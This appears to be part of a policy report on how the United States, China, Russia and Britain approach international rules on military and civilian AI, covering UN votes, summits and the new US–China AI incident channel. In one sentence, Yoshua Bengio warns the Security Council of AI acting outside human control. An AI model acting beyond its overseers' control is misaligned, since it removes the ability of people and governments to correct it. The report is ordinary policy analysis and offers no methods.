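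Britain voted for the Assembly's resolutions but did not want to be bound either. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report, says that more than 100 states wanted a binding law and that Britain, France and Germany resisted it along with the United States. This is thin evidence, but it fits Britain's long-standing position that the existing laws of war are enough. If it is right, the Assembly votes make Britain look further from Washington and Moscow than it is, because voting for a resolution that calls for more talks commits a government to little.

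Russia and the United States could each have blocked any agreement in Geneva, but both accepted a date, so the phrase "dead end" in Deen's headline is too gloomy. However, both can still block any outcome in 2028, and armies are already using these weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a short call to action. The hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. At the summit, the United States announced its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Britain later joined it, but China and Russia did not.

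The second summit took place in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, again without a Russian delegation. The United States and Britain endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", but China, which attended, did not. The blueprint contained the Western powers' wording on human control of nuclear weapons, which is broader than the wording Xi Jinping accepted in Lima two months later. China may have refused the blueprint partly for that reason, though it may equally have objected to who wrote it.

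The United States also declined to sign the declaration at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed, including Britain. Roughly 60 had signed at each of the earlier summits.

China's delegate, Li Chijiang, did not explain the refusal in the official summary of his remarks, which Geopolitechs translated. He said that weapon systems should always remain under human control, that armed forces should follow humanitarian law, and that China would not enter an AI arms race. He wanted governments to sort military uses of AI into tiers and manage each differently, much as Fu Ying's team had proposed grading weapons in the talks with Brookings. Little of this conflicts with a declaration on responsible use. China's objection probably had more to do with Li's other points, that rules should rest on broad consensus and that the UN should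 play its "due role".

Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run newspaper Beijing Daily, gave a fuller explanation, which Geopolitechs also summarised. In Jin's account, China considered the term "responsible use" too vague, feared that the declaration would lock in the advantage of countries that had adopted military AI early, and wanted to stay free to develop weapons while it caught up. Jin claimed that the United States wanted to protect its lead, write rules only with allies, and keep its intentions for autonomous weapons ambiguous.

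Jin's claim that Washington preferred rules made with allies appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which is a poor source on American motives, and it does not fit well with what happened. The United States did not sign the A Coruña declaration, although its signatories, many of them American allies, had drafted it outside the UN. Three months earlier, the American delegate had said the United States was glad to talk outside the UN. The simplest explanation is that by 2026 the administration did not want to sign any new international text on military AI in any forum, even a non-binding one.

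Jin also described two more convincing difficulties, which both countries share. Military AI is secret, so neither could check whether the other was keeping its word, and each would worry about being the only one to hold back. The technology also changes faster than diplomats can write rules, so general principles offer little protection against a specific danger such as a misread sensor in battle. But if the declaration was too general to restrain anyone, signing it would have carried little risk, and both governments had signed a similar text in 2023. The changes since then were mostly political. Washington had a new administration, and China was more confident of its own military AI and less willing to adopt other people's wording.

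The summits have been most useful as a source of text for the UN, since the Netherlands and South Korea, the two governments behind them, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions. China voted for those resolutions but refused the summit declarations of 2024 and 2026. This is consistent from Beijing's point of view, because a Dutch and South Korean proposal becomes more acceptable once it has gone through a body where every country has a vote.

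### UNIDIR's roundtable and the Geneva talks

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, runs the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), one of the few expert forums on military AI with people from all four countries. UNIDIR launched it with Microsoft at Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. The public member list in UNIDIR's *RAISE* has 26 names, and some members have chosen to stay off it.

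The Russian on the list is Vadim Kozyulin, who heads a research centre at the Diplomatic Academy, the Russian Foreign Ministry's training college. The two Chinese members are Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS, who helps run the dialogue with Brookings. The American members include Nate Allen of the Pentagon's Africa Center for Strategic Studies and an engineer from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a large military contractor. Four members work for British organisations, including the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute and the technology companies Advai and Cassi AI.

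The only serving government officials on the public list are from the Dutch Foreign Ministry and the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore. RAISE is therefore a track one-and-a-half dialogue overall, but it is closer to track two for the four countries, which have no serving officials on the list. UNIDIR says that membership does not imply any position on security questions, which may make it easier for Kozyulin to sit with British and American defence specialists during the war in Ukraine.

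Most participants at Bellagio came from industry and research. According to UNIDIR, they agreed on six priorities: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human role, data practices, management of a system throughout its life, and destabilisation. UNIDIR and Microsoft took the six to a session at the Seoul summit that September. The list covers most of the subject but omits the decisions that divide governments, such as which uses to ban. It is a reasonable start, though it contains little, if anything, that any of the four governments could reject.

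Microsoft's unusual role brings engineers into the discussions, which Xu and Sun found lacking in US–China talks on AI. But Microsoft also sells to armed forces and has an interest in how governments regulate that business. Russia's objection to including companies in the UN talks would also apply to RAISE, yet a Russian expert takes part in it.

UNIDIR has since held two conferences in Geneva for a wider audience, in March 2025 and on 18–19 June 2026. Diplomats, officers, engineers and campaigners attended the second, which had panels and technical demonstrations. The timing of the first conference is the clearest link to official talks. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution had asked governments and outside groups to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI, and UNIDIR (2026) notes that it held the conference before the deadline. Participants could therefore use what they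 heard in their submissions. Russia sent in a detailed paper even though it had voted against the process. The Secretary-General's report then became the basis for the 2025 resolution and the talks it called for.

UNIDIR calls its conference a channel for "substantive input" into negotiations but does not cite a sentence in any UN text that came from it. It also writes guidance for governments drafting military AI strategies, which probably matters more to smaller countries than to the four countries in this report. It has worked with the UN human rights office on a voluntary framework for companies. Statements in committee by the American and Russian delegations suggest that both would dislike the human rights part.

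The General Assembly's own talks followed a similar format. Under the 2025 resolution, governments were to meet in Geneva for three days in 2026, with two three-hour sessions a day. Companies, academics, campaigners and the Red Cross could attend. The UN's disarmament office would send the committee a factual summary that autumn, recording what governments said without requiring their agreement on it. The resolution did not specify how the sessions would be organised. Russia warned that they would repeat a May 2025 UN consultation on autonomous weapons, where, in its view, a limited number of states had restated familiar positions.

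Russia had some grounds for that prediction, but the format also has the advantage that governments that voted against the talks can still attend, listen and correct what others say about their armed forces, without endorsing anything. In October 2026 the UN began a further initiative on military AI, prompted by fears about what the technology could do to humanity, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Meanwhile, American and Russian officials took much the same positions in the Security Council as they had the year before.

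### The Security Council debates

The Security Council could in theory make binding rules on AI, but each of the four can veto any that would bind it. The Council's debates are more useful as a record of what each government was willing to say in front of the others.

Britain organised the UN Security Council's first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley Park summit, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said AI must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, a remark plainly aimed at China. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all.

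The United States presided over the next of these meetings, on 19 December 2024, a month before President Biden left office. By the following September, its position had reversed. South Korea held an open debate in which about 80 states took part, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Six weeks later, the United States voted against the resolution on military AI.

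France called another meeting on 23 September 2026. It invited Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. Bengio warned of AI that acts outside human control, a danger that no country could contain alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). All four said that the speed of development was creating risks and problems for regulators.

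Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, describe what the four governments said in reply:

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause |
| China | Countries should cooperate and give development and security equal weight |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe, make companies open about it and prepare for accidents; the benefits depend on regulation |
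| Russia | Humans must control AI, but each state should decide how; talks should be between governments, inclusive and based on consensus |

Kratsios again spoke for the United States. He responded to a proposal for a pause, although in this account none of the other three countries had made one. He was the least worried of the four countries' speakers, even though the heads of two leading American companies had just told the Council that their own technology was dangerous. Britain came closest to agreeing with the companies. Russia's position had changed a little since 2023. It now accepted that AI posed risks worth discussing at the UN, provided that no outsider could dictate its response to them.

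China's statement was the vaguest, perhaps deliberately. By calling for cooperation in general terms, China could avoid promising anything about its own models and still present itself as more reasonable than the United States, which rejected international controls. Shang and Tan work for China's state news agency, which had no reason to report any more pointed remarks the Chinese ambassador may have made.

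### A global framework within a year

The day before that meeting, Guterres proposed a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, in his speech to the General Assembly. In the same debate, Trump said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes both speeches.

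Guterres added a deadline on 23 November, when he asked governments at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another's accidents.

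He took the proposal to the Security Council the next day, in an open debate on settling conflicts amid rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking their risks. He compared AI companies with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, whom the public trusts because governments hold them to account. He also called the possible use of AI in nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe" and repeated his appeal for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which the Geneva conference had declined to promise three days earlier.

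The four countries' positions in September suggest how they will receive the proposal. The United States had already rejected it in substance. China likes the forum, since it has asked for years that the UN lead on AI, but independent oversight would mean outsiders examining Chinese models, and Chinese officials have been reluctant to accept that kind of openness in arms control. Britain wants testing, transparency and preparation for accidents, but would not want to share all its institute's methods with every UN member. Russia would attend talks run by consensus and use its veto there to block independent oversight.

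On 25 November, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The vote showed how hard it will be to find a majority for any single text. Guterres will not be in office to manage the negotiations on his proposal, because his term ends on 31 December 2026, eleven months before the deadline he set.

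## Russian and Chinese initiatives on AI governance

In July 2026 Russia and China both signed an agreement in Shanghai to create an intergovernmental organisation for AI. That November, a Russian-drafted resolution on civilian AI divided a UN General Assembly committee, and China voted for it. Western governments could not veto either project. Russia and China agree that a few Western states and companies should not set the rules for everyone else. They agree less on tactics, and China has been much better at winning other countries' support.

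### What Moscow and Beijing discuss with each other

Russian and Chinese officials held consultations on military AI in Beijing in early 2024. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, which announced the meeting on 1 February, they compared their doctrines, discussed the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons and found their approaches close. However, the two countries voted differently in the UN General Assembly. Russia voted against the resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons in both 2024 and 2025, while China did not vote against any of them.

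On 16 May 2024, two days after the US–China talks in Geneva, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement in Beijing, promising to set up regular consultations on AI and open-source technology and to coordinate their positions in international forums. At the start of 2025 Putin told his government and the state-controlled bank Sber to work more closely with China on AI. A Sber executive said the following month that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists.

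Little of this has produced public results. In autumn 2026, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, still described AI as a field that would be added to the two countries' cooperation, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster Vesti. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text on military AI or set up a hotline for warnings about accidents.

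Russia and China have cooperated more visibly on statements than on research. This may be partly because Russia can get much of what it needs without an agreement. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so a Russian engineer can download them like anyone else. China would gain little technology from Russia in return, and a Chinese firm that openly supplied the Russian military would risk Western sanctions. Cooperation on statements may be more visible because China gives up nothing by accepting Russia's diplomatic support.

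### BRICS

BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has since added members including Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. It gives Russia and China a larger audience with no Western governments. At the BRICS summit in Johannesburg in August 2023, Xi announced that members had agreed to start a study group on AI. In December 2024, Putin announced a network to link AI associations and developers from BRICS and other countries.

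BRICS leaders issued the group's fullest statement on AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance, for developing countries to have wider access to AI, and for respect for each state's right to regulate AI at home. They also called for limits on excessive data collection and fair payment to people whose work is used to train models. They did not set up an inspection body, a hotline for incidents or a common test for dangerous capabilities.

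Brazil and India would have resisted a more anti-Western text. Both work with American companies, and India was preparing to host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The statement is therefore better evidence of what Russia and China can get large developing countries to sign than of what the two would write alone.

### China's proposals of 2023 and 2025

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum on Chinese-funded infrastructure that Putin attended. Its position on safety had much in common with that of Western governments. It called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping them under human control, and working jointly to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing them. It also asked the major powers to be prudent with military AI.

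The differences were political. China opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls, and wanted an equal say for developing countries. It also said that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving country, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. Both a democracy worried about foreign disinformation and a government that treats all foreign criticism as interference could accept that last demand.

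Premier Li Qiang presented a longer action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Many of its 13 points were about spreading the technology, and covered computing infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy use and training for developing countries. The part on safety went a little further than the 2023 initiative by proposing to share information about threats and develop emergency responses. The plan also supported the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that UN members were then negotiating.

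Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its AI action plan, which promised to export American AI to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Governments that would never build a frontier model could now compare the American offer, which came with better chips, with China's offer of free models and a seat in a new organisation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

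Li proposed that organisation on the same day. Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In June 2026, China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide.

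Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. With China, these add up to 29, so it appears that the United States, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union did not sign.

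Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings the total to at least 34 countries, still a minority of the governments China invited to that month's conference. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations had official representatives there.

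Asia Times (2026) describes the conference's result as AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South. This probably refers to the 28 founders other than China, not to a separate set of agreements.

Russia's minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, signed the agreement in Shanghai, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026). In November Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting it, the formal step by which a state consents to be bound, and instructed the Foreign Ministry to notify China. It is unclear how many other founders have accepted the agreement, or how many must do so before it takes effect.

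*29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026), from the Russian service of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises the agreement by 29 countries to set up a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The organisation will be independent and based in Shanghai, and will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. Its members want AI to develop in a beneficial, safe and fair way, and take a "human-centred" approach. Eight months earlier, Russia had objected to that term in the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI. A vague term could do more damage in a text about weapons, but Russia also seems to mind such terms less when China proposes them.

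The new body's independence from the UN is a departure for China, whose 2023 initiative called for an institution within the UN framework. Guterres's presence at the ceremony suggests that he did not see the new body as a rival, or at least preferred not to treat it as one. A separate organisation benefits Beijing because China hosts it and faces no American objections within it.

The organization's membership seriously limits its value for security. China is the only known founder that builds frontier models, so any safety guidelines would mostly bind Chinese developers, who already answer to the Chinese government. The guidelines could still help countries that depend on Chinese models, if members insisted on seeing test results before using the models. But without the United States, the organization cannot do much about accidents that the two leading AI powers might blame on each other.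 The Paris Call, which neither the United States nor China signed, has a similar weakness.

### The Russian resolution of November 2026

The UN's work on civilian AI began with unusual agreement. In March 2024 the United States led the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors, according to Morning Star. That July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries develop AI, with American support. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and an annual global dialogue on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

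The agreement then broke down, first over the panel and later over Russia's draft.

| Date | Text | Led by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Help for developing countries | China | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and global dialogue | UN members jointly | Adopted without a vote |
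| February 2026 | Approval of the panel's 40 members | Secretary-General | Only the United States and Paraguay against |
| November 2026 | Support for the panel and dialogue; development | Russia | 79–57–47 in committee |

In February, the Trump administration strongly objected to the panel (AP, 2026) and was nearly alone in doing so. By November, countries that had supported the panel all along were among those opposing Russia's text.

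Russia's draft has 13 points. Its stated purpose was to review, in a meeting of governments, the first year of the panel and the dialogue, and to confirm members' support for both. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, lists other provisions: a central coordinating role for the UN, technology transfer, help for countries with little AI of their own, cultural and linguistic diversity, and stronger "digital sovereignty". The draft leaves out military AI. Under another clause, countries should respect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

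Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian draft resolution. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour, according to Stepunin (2026), in *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ*, an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper. China is not on the list of co-sponsors, although it had co-sponsored the American resolution two and a half years earlier. It may have wanted to help Russia without co-sponsoring a text that was bound to divide member states.

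Russian reports, which rely largely on Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes gives 47, a figure taken from the UN's press release. The higher number is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 countries, the same as in another vote the committee took at that meeting.

Opponents objected on different grounds:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It was probably thinking of open-source AI, since Chumakov said that some delegations had complained during the negotiations of too much attention to it.
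- The United Kingdom said that the vote itself showed the text had no consensus behind it.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. This was probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the Assembly's 2027–28 session.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

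Russia answered that the draft created no duplicate processes. Chumakov said his delegation had removed the most contentious passages, after others accused it of opening a parallel negotiation and quoting selectively from the dialogue's official summary. According to Kommersant, he accused Western states of hiding behind "various tricks" to postpone important decisions.

The result was weaker than Russia suggested. In the same batch of votes, a draft on trade and development won 134 votes, 55 more than Russia's draft. Many developing countries must therefore have withheld support from a text written in their name. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Some governments probably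 also disliked the co-sponsors, or did not want to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war in Ukraine.

The full Assembly was due to consider Russia's non-binding draft resolution in December 2026. Abstentions do not count as votes cast there, so if states voted as they did in committee, 58 per cent of the votes would be in favour. That is enough for an ordinary resolution, but short of the two-thirds required on questions the Assembly classes as important.

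### Who should write the rules

Russia and China both argue that a few companies and governments already decide how the rest of the world uses AI. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, cites a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, to describe the market as close to an oligopoly in which a few corporations in effect set the rules. Chumakov said the resolution's supporters did not want a few governments and companies to dictate their digital development, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

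The complaint has a factual basis. UNCTAD found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no part in any of the main international initiatives on AI governance. Britain left Russia out of the Bletchley summit, so Russia can fairly say that other governments wrote the summit's declaration without it.

But according to UNCTAD's figures on concentration, the 100 companies that account for about 40 per cent of the world's corporate spending on research are mainly American and Chinese. A developing country that replaced an American model with a Chinese one would still depend on a foreign supplier, though open weights would give it more freedom to adapt the model and run it on its own computers. Chinese commentators are fairly open about wanting influence for China in particular. In a commentary quoted by Asia Times, the state-run Global Times predicted that China would gain its rightful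 influence over AI rules and over who gets to use the technology.

Western governments object to these initiatives on two grounds, duplication and state control. The Europeans have a stronger case on duplication than the United States, which voted against the panel. They supported the panel and the dialogue from the start and do not want governments to reopen the terms every year. The duplication objection applies more strongly to the Shanghai organisation than to Russia's resolution, which endorses existing bodies.

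None of the objections reported from the committee mentioned state control, a criticism directed mainly at the word "sovereignty". In their 2015 agreement on information security, Russia and China promised to counter technologies that could destabilise a country's internal politics, and a government with that aim can use digital sovereignty to justify censorship. The Trump administration's action plan accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Brazil and India also speak of sovereignty, but mostly because they do not want to depend on foreign suppliers, and several European governments have begun to do so for the same reason. Russia's draft does not require censorship, and its human rights clause weighs against it, though few people would expect Russia or North Korea to apply that clause.

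Russia can also be criticised as inconsistent on consensus. It told the Security Council in September 2026 that talks on AI should rest on consensus, and it has used that argument against texts on military AI that passed with more than 160 votes. Two months later it put its own draft to a vote, and 57 countries opposed it. Britain complained about this lack of consensus but had itself voted for the military texts over Russian objections, so both governments seem to value consensus most when they are in the minority.

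### Russia's lost channels with Washington and London

Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia and the United States had direct channels they could have used to discuss AI. In 2013 the two governments agreed to warn each other of serious cyber incidents through the centres they already used for nuclear notifications, and to add a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin. A joint working group on cyber threats stopped meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

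In Geneva in June 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin started a new dialogue on strategic stability. It had one working group on future arms control and another on weapons and actions with strategic effects, a subject broad enough to include military AI. Their officials also began to discuss ransomware gangs. In January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested members of one such gang, REvil, and said it had acted at the request of the United States.

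The United States suspended the strategic talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In April, a senior official of Russia's Security Council said that the United States had also closed the cyber channel. Narrower contacts remained, including a telephone line that the two militaries had opened in March to avoid accidents around Ukraine.

Warnings about terrorism also continued. In March 2024 the United States told Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings of this kind as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. In November 2026 the website of the Russian parliament's newspaper reported that the United States had warned the FSB of a planned attack in Moscow. Governments on very bad terms can evidently keep passing on warnings, but the 2024 case is a discouraging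 precedent for any AI hotline, because the warning arrived and Putin took it for a manoeuvre.

Britain had fewer ties with Russia to lose, having suspended high-level contacts in 2018 after Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Salisbury. Its foreign and defence secretaries went to Moscow in February 2022 to try to prevent the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 Britain accused the FSB of a long hacking campaign against its politicians, and in May 2024 each country expelled the other's defence attaché, the officer who would normally handle a military misunderstanding. The embassies remain open. There is no public sign that British and Russian officials have discussed AI with each other since the invasion, except in meetings that included many other states.

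American and Russian officials resumed regular contact under President Trump in February 2025, mainly about Ukraine and the running of their embassies. AI has been a minor topic. In September 2025 Trump proposed an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. The Kremlin welcomed his wider call to end work on such weapons, but no talks on the AI system appear to have followed. In October 2026, according to a Sputnik headline, a Russian deputy foreign minister expressed concern about the American decision to rename AI "super intelligence".

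The best opening for talks on AI security is the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen in November 2026. Their declaration does not mention AI, but officials discussing false alarms in warning systems would almost inevitably ask what software those systems run. Russian experts have already discussed the subject with Americans and Britons at the nuclear roundtables, so their government would have earlier discussions to draw on.

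## The US–China talks of 2026 and the AI incident channel

China gained an official channel to Washington on AI in 2026, while Russia has lost most of its official contacts there. In May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI. In September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Neither government has published rules for the line, and there is no public record of the round of talks they planned for November.

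### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

The second Trump administration at first showed little interest in discussing AI with China. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company first gave it only to selected organisations, so they could repair their systems. American policy had rested largely on staying ahead of China, but a lead offers little protection if criminals steal such a model or a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one for anyone to download.

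Even people who distrusted Beijing began to favour limited talks. A former Biden official wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks with China* for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The article argued for keeping maximum pressure on China but said the presidents should discuss AI. It described current models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever created, with capabilities doubling every four months.

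Days before the summit, an American official told reporters that the administration wanted to "see if we should establish a channel of communication on AI matters", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). The timing suggests that Mythos changed minds in Washington, but its effect is hard to separate from that of progress by Chinese developers, whose models had become the main competitors to American ones. That progress gave American officials more reason to talk, since discussions about dangerous models are more useful when both sides have them.

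Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May. The week before, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to a commentary from Fudan University. On 19 May Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold one. His statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date, agenda or participants. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain, and they produced no public results for four months.

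### New York and Washington in September

On 16 September Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). Four days later Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, in New York. They discussed trade and AI at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

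Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used the customary words "candid, in-depth and constructive". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives more detail, reporting that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. Chinese state television later quoted the commerce ministry as saying the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. This description omits the Geneva meeting of 2024, but it explains why both governments then wrote of a "next" exchange in November.

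Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he said at the White House on the 24th that the two countries should each develop their own strengths "rather than guard against each other", and should work together to prevent the misuse of AI. In the same account, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

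Late that Friday night, a few hours after the visit ended, the White House published a fact sheet containing an agreement on AI. China published its own text on Saturday. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had already written in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that the presidents had finished without a formal agreement on AI.

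*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and the Chinese texts. They match almost sentence for sentence, so officials had evidently worked on the wording together. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The obvious difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, a term the White House said the two sides had agreed to use. The Chinese text says "AI" throughout.

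Neither government has defined its term, and the name could matter when someone has to apply the agreement. If SI is another word for AI, the channel covers everything from a frontier model to the software in a delivery drone. If SI means only the most advanced systems, the channel excludes an older program that misreads a radar image, even though that is a more likely cause of a military accident.

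China and the United States also agreed to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Xinhua lists the memorandum separately from the eight outcomes, which include the AI channel. An accident with an AI-enabled weapon could fall under either arrangement or both. If it fell under both, two offices in each capital might send different accounts of the same event.

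### Whether the November round took place

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next exchange to cover ways of assessing advanced models before release and the need for human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also said, "Our interests will not always coincide," as quoted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and he made no commitment to slow the development of AI.

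A week later the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it was their third meeting of the year. On 24 November an article by Abiri (2026) on the website of the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the next dialogue as due that month.

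Neither government appears to have published a date, a list of participants or a result for a separate November round. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted Shenzhen as the exchange, since both Bessent and He went there. The round may also have been delayed. The Geneva talks, for example, began half a year after the presidents agreed to hold them.

The two sides described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI risks and says that AI must always remain under human control, a broader statement that does not commit either country's armed forces to anything specific. The account also reports that Trump proposed more cooperation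 on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Chinese officials are evidently willing to use the American term when reporting Trump's words, but not Xi's.

The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US–China relations as a whole that could cover AI. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version | Status |
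|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue | Agreed |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 | No public record of a separate round |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Agreed in principle; no sign that it is working |
| Assessing models before release | On Bessent's agenda | Not in the official text | American proposal |
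| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI in general under human control | No joint wording |
| Grading risks; deadlines for reports | Not in the official text | Proposed in state-linked media | Chinese proposal, unofficial |
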